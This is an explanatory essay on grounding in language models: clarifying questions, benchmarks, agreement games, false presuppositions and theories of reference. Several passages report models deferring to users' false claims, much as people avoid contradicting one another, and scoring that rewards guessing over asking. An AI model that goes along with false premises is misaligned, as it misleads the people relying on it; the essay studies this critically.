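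Some words for perceptible properties are difficult too. B's classifier can only output yes or no, which doesn't suit a vague word like "tall". Whether something is tall also depends on what kind of thing it is, since a skyscraper the height of a tall person would be very short. At the time of the slides, Larsson was working on a classifier that would output a probability and take into account the kind of thing being described.

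The most serious limitation is that B always defers to A. If A confuses left with right, B will learn to confuse them too. Both will still say "okay" at the right moments and share common ground about where everything is, but their words would mislead anyone else. Larsson acknowledges that he modelled only the simple case in which one agent defers to the other. People also negotiate and sometimes argue about word meanings, but he had not yet connected these strategies to perception.

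Larsson and Cooper offer part of a remedy. In their view, a speaker who meets a new use of a word first gives it a meaning for that conversation only. The meaning may later spread to similar situations and finally to the speaker's language as a whole. This could depend on how often the speaker has met it and how many of the people who used it seemed to be experts. A robot that worked this way could accept its owner's use of "blue mug" without changing what it calls blue elsewhere. Larsson and Cooper don't have a precise rule for when a meaning should spread, and any such rule would need a way to recognise an expert.

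Even with a reliable partner, the learner has a lot to work out. In an example Larsson and Cooper invented, a child at the zoo says "That's a nice bear" and an adult answers "Yes, it's a nice panda." The child can tell that "panda" applies to this animal, but not what makes it a panda, though she might guess that it is the black and white colouring. She also can't tell whether a panda is a kind of bear, and Larsson and Cooper admit that they aren't sure either.

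## Where do the two senses conflict in practice?

The two senses conflict when a person's description doesn't match what a robot's camera shows, because designers have to choose which one the robot follows. A robot that always defers to the person will converse smoothly, even if it learns to confuse left with right. If it always relies on its camera instead, it may get more facts right, but it will argue with its owner about things like whether a mug is blue.

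Other disagreements about grounding are only about the word. One laboratory might call its model grounded because it can find objects in photographs, while another might say it isn't grounded because it never asks users what they mean, and both could be right. To check whether they disagree about anything else, each laboratory can describe what it wants the system to do, without using the word "grounding". If the descriptions match, they disagree only about the word.

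### What researchers linked to what

Chandu and colleagues documented the disagreement over the word. They searched S2ORC, a large collection of academic papers, for work from 1980 to 2020 that mentioned grounding in its title or abstract. For each paper, they recorded whether it introduced a new task or dataset, whether it covered more than one language, and what data, task and technique it used. They also noted how much of the world each paper dealt with, from text alone to sights and sounds, physical action and social life.

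Selecting papers that contain the word "grounding" is a sensible way to learn how researchers use the term, but it is less useful for learning how much they study conversation, because it would miss a paper on clarifying questions that never used the word.

Researchers linked text to images especially often, but also to videos, tables, equations, brain signals and smells. New datasets multiplied during the 2010s, most of all for images, but datasets of conversations and of robots interacting with people did not grow in the same way.

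Chandu and colleagues call most of this work *static grounding* and contrast it with *dynamic grounding*. Suppose someone asks a robot to put the dragon fruit on the rack. In static grounding, the robot links "dragon fruit" and "rack" to two objects and moves the fruit. Everyone assumes the correct links already exist, so the robot only has to find them. In dynamic grounding, the robot and the person may have to establish the links first. If the robot doesn't know what a dragon fruit is, it asks, and the person says it is the reddish-pink one. If there are several racks, it asks which one to use.

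After the questions, the robot still has to find the fruit and the rack. This may be why Chandu and colleagues claim that the conversational definition "subsumes" the engineering one. If they are right, every link between text and data is part of building common ground.

Steels and Belpaeme's solitary agents learned to tell colour chips apart without talking to other agents, so they had internal categories connected to colours but no common ground.

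A program that captions a million photographs overnight uses words, and could do so even if nobody ever read the captions. Researchers in language processing would call that grounding. The program learned its words from people, but it isn't trying to reach an understanding with any of them. This example answers a possible objection that the agents above have no words, and that the claim was only about linking *text* to things.

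Chandu and colleagues' own account of how grounding proceeds fits this better than their claim does. They divide the process into four stages, starting with *localization*, such as finding the blue sweater in a room, which they say depends on the agent alone. In the later stages, the agent checks the result against outside knowledge, applies common sense, and settles on a meaning with a particular person. So localization can happen without a conversation, even though a conversation about the sweater may require it.

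The mistake matters if it leads researchers to expect that work on conversation will also connect words to the world. A robot that learns to ask "which rack?" has not become better at seeing racks. Chandu and colleagues want more datasets in which people have to establish what they mean, but this recommendation doesn't depend on the two kinds of grounding being connected.

### Tests with one right answer

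Most benchmarks pair each question with one correct answer. This works well for measuring static grounding, because the tester can compare the system's answer with the data. But a system that asks a clarifying question, such as "Which rack?", scores nothing because its reply doesn't match the answer key. A system that guesses will sometimes be right, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to make the system guess.

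*FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 173 ambiguous questions in English and Chinese. Each has a "default" reading, which a non-expert might assume, and an "intended" reading, which the user has in mind. One question is what Meta's operating income was. For 2023, the answer is $46.75 billion for the whole company, or $62.87 billion for the segment that contains its apps. Both figures are in the company's filings.

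The researchers graded the same answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, against each reading. The model had access to the relevant filings but couldn't ask questions. It scored 37.0 per cent against the default readings and 12.1 per cent against the intended ones, so its score would have been about three times as high on a conventional benchmark that used the default readings as its answer key.

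Part of that gap comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They discarded any question for which a model, answering without clarification, guessed the intended reading in at least two of ten attempts, so guessing rarely works on the questions that remain. The result shows how badly a single answer key *can* mislead, but not how much it misleads on ordinary questions.

It would also be a mistake to give credit merely for asking. For eleven of sixteen models, the option to ask the user yes-or-no questions did not improve accuracy. GPT-5 scored 20.2 per cent when it could choose whether to ask, and only 1.5 per cent when the researchers made it ask four times. When they simply told it which reading the user intended, it scored 95.4 per cent. It could evidently find the right figure, but it couldn't get the necessary information from the user and then use it. (A real user might have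 helped more than the simulated one, which could only answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know".)

Some newer benchmarks therefore score the whole exchange. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), a second model plays the user and answers when the system asks a question, then grades the reply when the system gives a final answer. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also counts each extra turn against the system and records how often it keeps asking until the benchmark forces it to answer. These designs reward a system for asking useful questions and stopping once it has enough information.

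### Games that end in agreement

Training data can have the same fault as the tests. Schlangen (2019), in *Grounded Agreement Games*, criticizes the well-known Visual Dialogue dataset, in which one person asks questions about a picture and another answers them. The people who produced it had fixed roles and an easy task, so they never had to deal with a misunderstanding. A model trained on their conversations can become good at answering questions about pictures, but it has no examples of repair to learn from.

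Schlangen proposes *agreement games* as an alternative. Two players receive a question and the information they need to answer it, which may be divided between them. They can write freely to each other. The game ends when one player proposes an answer and the other explicitly accepts it. The organisers may add a reward based on the quality of the answer. If the information includes pictures, Schlangen calls the game a *grounded* agreement game. In Clark's terms, the rules raise the grounding criterion, because the players can't finish until they have established that they agree.

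One example comes from MeetUp, the game with virtual rooms that Mohapatra and colleagues later annotated. Two players had to meet in a utility room. One thought she had arrived, "if I understand utility room", because she saw a washer and dryer. The other had also been wondering what the term meant. They soon realised that they were in different rooms, but the term's meaning came up again, and one of them looked up a definition online. Nobody had told them to discuss it, but they couldn't finish the game without knowing what counted as a utility room.

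In MatchIt, a simpler game, the players only have to decide whether they are looking at the same photograph. In one round, a player described a white kitchen and the other said he was in a bathroom. The first player noticed something in her picture that looked like a big bath, so she asked whether his room was all white and whether he was sure it was a bathroom. He looked again and said it wasn't. In a third game, two players had to describe the difference between two groups of birds. One proposed the colour of the feet and the other the colour of the feathers, and their final answer used both.

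These conversations contain the checks and repairs that Visual Dialogue lacks, so they are better for studying communicative grounding. Most of the players' effort goes into finding out what the other person sees or means. A model could also learn from them when to question its own description of a picture, as the player with the "bathroom" did.

In an agreement game such as MatchIt, a reward for the correct decision would show that the players had compared their pictures successfully, but not that they had used the right words. Two players who both called the kitchen a bathroom would have done just as well. The game therefore complements a test with an answer key but can't replace it.

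### Agreement without truth

Two friends wrongly believe that a museum opens on Mondays, and they arrange to meet inside it next Monday. Their plan will fail even though they understand each other perfectly and their common ground includes the supposed opening hours, the day and the meeting place.

A shared misnomer is usually less harmful. The woman and her robot can call a greenish mug "the blue mug" for years, and the only person it might confuse is a visitor. Chandu and colleagues accept this as long as communication succeeds, and say that what two speakers agree on "need not be the same as the ground truth". That seems right for the name of a mug, but not for the opening hours of a museum, which may be closed even if both speakers agree that it's open.

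In both cases the speakers actually agree. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin et al., 2022) describes "false agreements", in which partners wrongly believe they have coordinated. Chai's robot produced one when it said "Got it" after linking a name to the wrong object. Better communicative grounding would have exposed that error, but it wouldn't help the two friends, because neither has any reason to question what the other says.

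Many conversations fall between these cases, because only one speaker holds the false belief. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives the example of Peter, who asks Mary how old the king of France is. Mary knows France has no king. If she says "65", the conversation continues smoothly, but Peter will assume she also believes France has a king. If she tells him there is no king, she embarrasses him a little but prevents a misunderstanding.

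The researchers tested how language models handle such questions about German politics. They took their facts from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official website that helps voters compare parties, which listed party positions on 38 claims before the 2024 European election. For four parties, they wrote direct questions, such as whether it was true that a party supported border controls. They also wrote loaded questions that assumed a party held a position it did not hold, such as whether voters had *discovered* that the party wanted to abolish the euro.

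The researchers put 294 direct questions and 882 loaded ones, all in German, to GPT-4o and two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, asking each question three times. Seven people then judged whether each answer to a loaded question rejected the false claim, went along with it or left the matter unclear. An admission of not knowing also counted as a rejection.

| Model | Rejected the false claim | Went along with it | Unclear | Direct questions answered correctly |
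|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.1% | 41.4% | 20.5% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.1% | 51.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4% | 64.1% | 25.5% | 61.6% |

Lack of knowledge explains some of the failures, since Llama did little better than a coin toss on the direct questions. But even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it rejected the false claim in all three answers to only 53 per cent of the loaded questions.

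When GPT-4o had answered almost all the direct questions about a fact incorrectly, it went along with the false claim every time for 85 per cent of the loaded questions. Like the friends in the museum example, the model and the user share the error, and nothing in the conversation gives either of them a reason to question it.

Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that models may imitate people's reluctance to contradict each other. GPT-4o answered 89.5 per cent of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6 per cent when it was no. Mistral's scores were 80.1 and 43.1 per cent. These results fit the suggestion, but a tendency to say yes for any other reason would produce the same pattern.

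The study shows a conflict between accuracy and keeping a conversation smooth, but a smooth conversation is not the same as a well-grounded one. Mary's correction is itself a grounding act, since she and Peter can't have accurate common ground without it. Correcting Peter therefore serves both accuracy and communicative grounding, while answering "65" would be more polite. The two kinds of grounding conflict only when nobody in the conversation knows the truth.

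Those models date from 2024, and later ones do better, though unevenly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models that reason in writing before they answer, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It presented each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting it. The models failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims overall, and 37 to 70 per cent when the wording was most insistent.

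The model-comparison site Arena reports an even wider range for 100 nonsensical questions that use real technical terms. The share of answers that clearly objected ranged from 2 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 91 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 at 48 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the three models that graded the answers. These differences suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on how developers train a model.

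### The cost of correcting people

All of Arena's questions were nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100 per cent. Lachenmaier and colleagues likewise analysed only the loaded questions with false assumptions. Neither result shows whether a model objects only when it should.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested models on both kinds of question. They compared several methods for getting models to detect false presuppositions, and found that the methods that caught more of them also tended to "correct" more true ones. The main weakness was in checking the facts. For example, they gave Gemini 3 Flash a set of statements about cancer that questions might take for granted. Without documents to consult, it rejected most of the statements, whether true or false, so it classified 93 per cent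 of the false ones correctly but only 33 per cent of the true ones.

How much this matters depends on how often people's questions contain false assumptions. The researchers labelled 100 real questions to chatbots and found one in about 13 per cent of them. They then calculated an overall score for each method:

overall score = 0.13 × score on questions with a false presupposition + 0.87 × score on the others.

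Both scores run from 1 to 5. A method that gains one point on the first kind of question is worth using only if it loses less than 0.13 / 0.87, or about 0.15 points, on the other kind. Simply letting the model answer was the best method by this measure.

The 13 per cent is rough because it comes from only 100 questions, and the formula treats every mistake as equally serious. Someone who asks how long to wait before a "safe" second dose may be in danger if nobody challenges the word, while someone who receives a needless correction has usually lost only a few seconds. A medical chatbot should therefore probably object more often than the formula implies. Good conversation here depends on knowledge, because without better fact-checking most of the chatbot's objections would be wrong.

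A reply can often correct the user and answer the question too. In *FPCO-Dialog*, Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed 1,080 pictures to 20 models that accept images. They asked three questions that described something in the picture correctly, then seven that misdescribed it, for instance by calling a train a bus. In one dialogue about a pickup truck, the user called it a sedan and asked which way it was facing. One model answered only that it was facing left. Another also said that it was a pickup truck, not a sedan.

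On average, the models corrected about 56 per cent of errors about what a thing was, 41 per cent of errors about properties such as colour, and 15 per cent of errors about location. Ma and colleagues deliberately don't count uncorrected errors as mistakes by the model. If only one vehicle is in the picture, "the sedan" is as clear as "the blue mug" was, and a listener may reasonably let the error pass. But their measure can't distinguish a model that detected the error and let it pass from one that didn't detect it.

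### Faithful to the transcript

Epistemic grounding, the sense in which companies advertise "grounded" answers, adds to the confusion about the word. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) studied assistants that answer questions about meetings. They gave three OpenAI models the transcripts of 20 meetings and used another, GPT-5.2, to search for natural questions that the three models would answer badly. GPT-5.2 also graded each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the transcript and for completeness, without seeing why the search had chosen the question.

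An answer counted as a "grounding failure" when either grade was 3 or lower. The failure rate was 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 15.3 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. These rates are probably higher than a typical user would see, because the search looked for weak points. They also include answers in which every statement was correct but something important was missing.

Faithfulness to a transcript is neither semantic nor communicative grounding. If a manager wrongly says in a meeting that a product will launch in May, an assistant that reports "May" is faithful to the transcript but wrong about the launch. If two people called Sam attended, an assistant can faithfully describe one Sam's decision when the user was asking about the other. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, use "grounding" in Harnad's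 sense and look for it in the computations inside a network. A meeting assistant could do better on Khairy's measure without any change in the grounding that Wu and colleagues study.

Even so, many of the assistants' failures came from not following the conversation. The most common type, at 27.3 per cent, was a confident paraphrase of something ambiguous. If a designer says "let's make this smaller", an assistant might report that the team chose a smaller screen, although "this" could have meant the whole device. Someone in the room could have asked what the designer meant. The assistant has only the transcript, but it could tell the user that the remark was unclear.

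In another 13.4 per cent of failures, the assistant presented a tentative idea as a firm decision. To avoid this, it must work out whether the other people in the meeting accepted a proposal or merely heard it. A "yeah" on the transcript could mean either, just as an "uh huh" did for Mohapatra's annotators. So an assistant may need to judge other people's common ground to be faithful to its source.

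### A restaurant guide that needs all three

In *The Need for Grounding in LLM-based Dialogue Systems*, Jokinen (2024) argues that a robot talking with people needs several kinds of grounding at once. *Visual grounding* connects words to what the robot sees, *knowledge grounding* to stored facts, and *conversational grounding* to what the speakers have been discussing.

In one of Jokinen's examples, a robot has been recommending restaurants and the user asks about "the last one". The user means To the Herbs, which the robot has just mentioned, but the robot takes it to mean Pesche Doro, the last restaurant in its database. More facts about the restaurants wouldn't help, because the robot's information about both may already be perfect. It needs to ask which one the user means or keep track of what it has said.

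Other errors need other remedies, such as a better database if the robot gives an old address, or better vision if it can't tell a cup from a bowl. Jokinen also points out that a robot with both visual and conversational grounding can judge whether what a person says is true of the room they are in, and ask about it if it isn't.

To combine these abilities, Jokinen proposes storing information in a *knowledge graph*, a database of things and the relations between them. It would hold facts about the world, each user's preferences and a record of the current conversation, and would separate what only one party knows from what both know. The work is still in progress, and the examples are better evidence that several kinds of grounding are needed than that a knowledge graph would provide them.

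A separate record of the user's beliefs would at least let the robot notice a disagreement. Suppose a user is sure that To the Herbs serves pizza, but according to the database it doesn't. The robot can store both claims without mixing them up, but it still has to decide whether to mention the disagreement. It probably should if she is about to go there for pizza, and it could say nothing if she only wants the address.

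## Do the words of a model trained on text refer to anything?

Most people in the debate accept that if a text-trained model's words refer to anything, they do so through people, since the model has had no direct contact with things like mugs or cities. They disagree about whether the model can refer to things through this indirect connection, or whether only the people who wrote its training text and those who read its answers can.

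### An octopus on the telegraph cable

The best-known argument against the model comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They distinguish *form*, which is anything observable about language, such as marks, pixels, bytes or movements of the mouth, from *meaning*, which is a relation between form and something outside language. In conversation, that something is a *communicative intent*, or what the speaker wants to get across. If E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents, meaning is a set of pairs:

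M ⊆ E × I.

Understanding an expression means working out what the speaker intends by it. When someone in a stuffy room says "It's warm in here", the speaker may want somebody to open the window, and that intent concerns an actual window.

A model trained only on text receives expressions but not the intents behind them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation between the two, however much text it gets.

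They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, here called Ann and Bob, are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages over a telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is excellent at statistics and learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering Ann in Bob's place.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk but fail when something new came up. In one of their scenarios, retold in the essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, Ann builds a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions and asks what Bob thinks. The octopus can't imagine what would happen if someone followed them, because it can't connect "rope" or "coconut" to anything. Replying "Cool idea, great job!" might work if Bob used to say that a lot, but only because Ann would read some sense into it. In another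 scenario, a bear is chasing Ann and she needs advice at once, so a vague compliment wouldn't help her.

Language models have done much better than this. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that they often give plausible answers when asked how to build a coconut catapult. Ann's request was harder, since she wanted an opinion on her own design, but current chatbots also criticise designs and suggest improvements. The prediction was wrong as a forecast of what systems trained mostly on text could do.

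It doesn't follow that form alone was enough. The octopus had overheard only one pair of castaways, whereas a chatbot has learned from a great many descriptions of catapults, ropes and bears. Developers have also trained the chatbot on people's judgements of its answers, and often on images, so it doesn't fully match the learner Bender and Koller had in mind.

The part of the octopus argument that still holds never depended on the octopus failing. Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story so that the castaways may never notice the switch, and admit that the octopus's "coconut" still doesn't seem to be about coconuts. This version of the argument makes no prediction, so no chatbot's performance could refute it. But Bender and Koller have to defend its premise that words mean something only if whoever produces them has something to communicate.

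That premise is plausible for conversation, but it doesn't settle whether words refer. Someone who says "Lisbon" in her sleep isn't trying to communicate, but she has arguably still referred to Lisbon. Coelho Mollo and Millière set communicative intent aside as a more complicated matter and ask only whether a model's words and the internal states behind them are about anything.

They also doubt that form and meaning can be separated so neatly. "Veni, vidi, vici" lists three events in the order they happened. "If you study hard, you will pass the exam" marks one event as depending on another. Text is full of such traces of how the world is arranged, and a learner with enough text can pick them up. But carrying these traces is not enough for reference, since a tree's rings carry traces of past summers without referring to them.

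### Two conditions for reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière need a theory that tells a tree ring apart from a thought about last summer. They take one from *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that explain what a representation is about by what it is for. In the version published in February 2026, an internal state refers to something in the world if it meets two conditions:

- *Information*: the state carries information about the thing.
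- *Selection*: evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carries that information.

Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. But every effect carries information about its cause, so if that were enough for representation, every effect would be a representation. For a state of a system to represent something, the system must use the information the state carries, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong.

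The selection condition makes error possible, as it did for the robot that mistook a mule in fog for a horse. In Kanizsa's triangle, an illusion, people see the edges of a white triangle that isn't there because edge-detecting cells in the brain respond anyway. Their response is an error because evolution selected these cells for detecting edges. Similarly, a heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood because pumping kept the owners of earlier hearts alive.

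A text-trained model meets the information condition indirectly. People who work with enriched uranium write about it, and their writing shapes the model's weights. Most people have never been near enriched uranium and know of it through a similar chain, but their thoughts are still about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the model's states acquired their meaning through people, but deny that those states still depend on people to have meaning once the model has been trained.

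The selection condition is harder to meet. A model's immediate task is to predict the next token, and a prediction is correct if it matches the text. If a writer mistakenly wrote "The capital of Australia is Sydney", then "Sydney" was the correct prediction, even though the capital is Canberra.

Further training can change the standard. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare pairs of answers purely for factual accuracy. Developers then use the judges' choices to adjust the model by *direct preference optimisation*, a common alternative to the reinforcement learning described earlier. For each pair, training pushes up the quantity

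log(*p*(A) / *p*₀(A)) − log(*p*(B) / *p*₀(B)).

A is the answer the judges preferred and B is the one they rejected. *p*₀ is the probability the model gave an answer before this training, and *p* is the probability it gives now. At the start, the quantity is 0. Suppose the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "Sydney" 0.4, and training changes these to 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the quantity rises to about 1.86.

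According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, internal states that help produce such changes persist because they carry information about Australia, so carrying that information becomes their function. If the model later outputs that the capital is Sydney, that output is wrong about Australia, not just an unusual prediction.

The formula is open to objection because it has no term for Australia. The country affects training only through the judges, and if every judge believed that the capital was Sydney, the same procedure would favour states that produce "Sydney". One could therefore say that training selects states for tracking what the judges believe. Philosophers have a similar argument about whether a frog's detector is for flies or for small dark moving things, since frogs also snap at moving pellets. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries about exact content misguided, because they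 think a theory of representation should be judged as a scientific explanation. That may be fair for frogs, but whether a state is about a country or about people's opinions of it is hard to set aside in a debate over whether a language model's words refer to anything outside language. Coelho Mollo and Millière have to defend the premise that selecting answers people *judge* accurate is a way of selecting for accuracy. That premise is most convincing when the judges look up the facts.

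Grindrod (2024) objects instead that models are already impressive before this training, so it seems odd that "a relatively marginal procedure" should make the difference between words that are about something and words that aren't. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and being about something are separate matters. An edge detector, for example, is very simple but still represents edges. The extra training adds a standard of correctness outside the text, and a small amount of training can do that.

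The emphasis on history has a stranger consequence, which they accept. If someone filled an untrained network with random weights and happened to get exactly the weights of a finished chatbot, the two would give the same answers to every question, but only the trained one's words would refer to anything. A brief period of training would give the copy's words some reference too. If this is right, a model's answers can't establish that its words refer unless they are combined with information about how the model came to be.

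The theory's requirements for reference are also easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's Brains Blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks how a chatbot differs from a PID controller, a device that can keep an oven at a steady temperature. People also tune the controller and decide whether it has succeeded. The theory may well imply that some state of the controller represents the oven's temperature. Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly say that reference doesn't show that something has a mind, which makes this implication less awkward.

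### Learning a board from a list of moves

Their argument from accuracy training doesn't cover a model that has only learned to predict text. For such a model, they offer a more tentative argument based on board games.

In the board game Othello, players flip each other's discs, which are black on one side and white on the other. Researchers trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict a legal next move using only lists of moves, without showing it a board or giving it the rules. They could still work out from the network's internal states what was on each square. When they altered those states as if they had flipped a disc, the network began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

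Altering the states changes what the network does, which shows that the network uses the information in them. Finding a pattern in the states that matches the board would not be enough to show this, because an observer might find a pattern that the network never uses. Training presumably kept these states because knowing the position makes it possible to predict the legal moves. Together, the network's use of the states and this reason for keeping them provide the structure that the two conditions require.

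A later analysis by Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network encodes squares most simply as "mine" or "theirs" rather than as black or white. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that a model's states may divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts, and the "mine" or "theirs" encoding is a mild example.

It is unclear how far the result extends. A list of Othello moves completely determines the position, so tracking the board is an excellent way to predict the next move. What people write about Lisbon does not determine the facts about the city, and often the best way to predict what someone will write about it is to track what people believe, including their mistakes. One could also ask how far outside the text the board is, since a computer generated many of the training games and nobody played them on a physical board.

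The match between Othello-GPT's internal states and the board would not be enough for reference by itself. As language models get larger, they seem to arrange their vectors more like models trained only on images do, which might suggest that both have captured the world. In a preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière warn against concluding that the language model's vectors therefore refer to what is in the images, because matches between two structures are too easy to find. For example, the twelve hours on a clock face correspond to the twelve months in a year, but "three o'clock" doesn't refer to March.

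### Cameras and bodies

On the two-condition theory, a camera isn't necessary for reference, because training for accuracy can give a text-only model what it needs. A camera also isn't sufficient, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's main example is CLIP, a 2021 model that learns to match images with captions. They see no standard of success beyond the matching that would make CLIP's states about dogs rather than about pictures and captions, so they consider it a poorer candidate for reference than a chatbot that can't see.

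This seems to underrate CLIP. Captions are usually true of their pictures, so a state that responds to dogs would help a model pick out the photograph captioned "a dog on a beach". If predicting moves can select for states that track a board, it is unclear why matching captions couldn't select for states that track dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière say only that they doubt it, and their doubt is in tension with their optimism about Othello-GPT.

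Their case about bodies, which concerns robots in which a separate controller carries out a language model's commands, is stronger. In SayCan, a system of this kind from 2022, the language model's weights would stay the same even if the robot dropped every mug it picked up, because nobody trained the model on the results. A body contributes only if success and failure shape the internal states the model uses to process language, as they do in vision-language-action models.

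### Reference by hearsay

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer a less demanding route to reference, one that doesn't depend on accuracy training. They start from the tradition of Putnam, who could talk about elms without being able to recognise one, and of Saul Kripke, who argued that a name refers to its bearer through a chain of speakers.

*Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) discusses one of their examples, in which a man called Luke reads a one-sentence article: "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke knows nothing else about Peano, and the sentence is false, since Gödel proved this. Yet when Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. The name was already connected to Peano before Luke read it, so he has to do very little to use it to refer to Peano.

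Mandelkern and Linzen think language models may be in Luke's position. The strings of symbols in a model's training text are words that people have used to talk about things, and these words have what Mandelkern and Linzen call "natural histories". If Luke's "Peano" refers because of its history, a model's may too. This would apply even to a model that had only learned to predict text, and to words for which nobody had ever checked the model's accuracy.

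Ostertag thinks a word's history of use isn't enough to make a model's words refer. One obstacle is that Kripke requires a speaker who borrows a word to intend to keep its reference, and it is an open question whether a model can intend anything. Ostertag also argues that history is too coarse to determine what a word refers to, even when people use it.

The argument starts from Putnam's Twin Earth, an imaginary planet just like ours except that the stuff in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. People there call it "water", but their word refers to XYZ and ours to H₂O. History seems to explain the difference, because H₂O played a part in how our word came into use and XYZ didn't. But history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, because whenever people pointed at water they were also pointing at oxygen.

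Ostertag doubts that we can choose between them by appealing to experts without bringing in the beliefs and abilities that Mandelkern and Linzen hoped to do without. Chemists don't call pure oxygen "water", and the rest of us defer to chemists. But chemists also ask for a glass of water that is full of minerals, so we would have to defer only to their scientific use. Even their scientific use varies, since ordinary water will do for a warm water bath but an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes may need something more specific. Someone therefore has to select the right uses.

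This is a good argument against the view that history alone creates reference, but it is less clear that it rules out borrowing reference from other speakers. Something about English speakers has settled that "water" means water and not oxygen, even if we can't say what. Luke doesn't have to settle it again before he asks for a glass of water, and perhaps a model doesn't have to before it uses the word.

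Mandelkern and Linzen therefore most need to defend the premise that a model borrows a word *as* a word of the language, with at most a very slight intention, instead of merely reproducing it as a photocopier does. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a photocopied sentence means what its author meant, but a language model mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before, so there is no author whose meaning they could simply have.

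In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy (2024) reject Mandelkern and Linzen's starting point. They take an *internalist* position, on which the source of meaning is inside the speaker rather than in the history of the word. On this view, a long chain of earlier speakers can't make up for something the last speaker lacks.

### Solving the problem or getting round it

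Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models benefit from words that people have already connected to the world. They argue that by relying on these connections, models get round the symbol grounding problem without solving it.

The three set out the argument in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects and the arrows between them. A person who wants to know something can take either of two routes. She can consult texts and interpret them, or she can write a prompt, have a model turn it into an output, and interpret that. Let *h* be her situation, including what she knows and what she wants to find out. P_human(*h*) is the set of claims that an ideal reader could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(*h*) is the set that she draws from the model's output. The model has served her well if

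P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

that is, if everything she gets from it is something she could have got from the texts. Floridi and colleagues define a hallucination as any claim that falls outside the larger set.

By this definition, a model hallucinates if it makes up a museum's opening hours and happens to be right, but not if it repeats the wrong hours from reliable but outdated sources. The standard is what people have written and could justify, which differs from the standard that Coelho Mollo and Millière think accuracy training provides.

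The diagram has one more arrow, which runs directly from people to the world and stands for experience, such as seeing that snow is white. The model has no such arrow. It is also the user who gives an output meaning.

The diagram shows the view clearly but isn't an argument for it. Floridi and colleagues chose where to draw the arrows, and someone who thought that the model's outputs already had meanings would draw them differently. The diagram also makes people and models look alike on the subject of uranium, which most people know about only from texts. To distinguish them, Floridi and colleagues have to defend the premise that borrowed content is enough only for someone who also has direct experience of other things. This premise is close to Harnad's view that some words need a direct connection to the world before the rest can do without one.

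The two camps disagree about whether a chatbot's sentences need human interpreters to be about anything, not just about whether to call the same thing "solving" or "getting round". Suppose everyone who can read disappeared tomorrow and a chatbot went on printing sentences about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière are committed to saying that the sentences would still be about uranium. For Floridi and colleagues, they would be strings of characters, since nobody would be left to interpret them.

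### The hungry frog

Cojocariu challenges the selection condition. Teleosemantics was developed for animals and is convincing for them. A frog whose fly detector fires at shadows goes hungry, so over many generations the frogs with working detectors survived. Flies matter to the frog, and its connection to them exists whether or not anyone describes it.

A language model has nothing like this at stake. Training selects it for producing text that people approve of, and whatever connection to the world this involves belongs to those people. Cojocariu calls the model's causal relation to things "inherited ancestry", in contrast with the frog's own dealings with flies. This objection goes further than the worry about mistaken judges, because even if the judges were always right, the connection to the facts would be theirs and not the model's.

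One reply is that people are sometimes in the same position. A student who has never handled uranium learns to use the word correctly because a teacher marks her answers, and the teacher has probably never handled any either. Cojocariu can answer that the student can already build on her own experience of metal, heat and danger.

Another reply is that not all training depends on people's approval. Developers also have models write programs, run the programs automatically and reward the models when the programs pass a set of tests. People write the tests, but a program that deletes the wrong file fails because of what happened to the file, whatever anyone thinks of the program. On the selection condition, this makes "file" a better candidate for reference than "mug" in a model trained this way.

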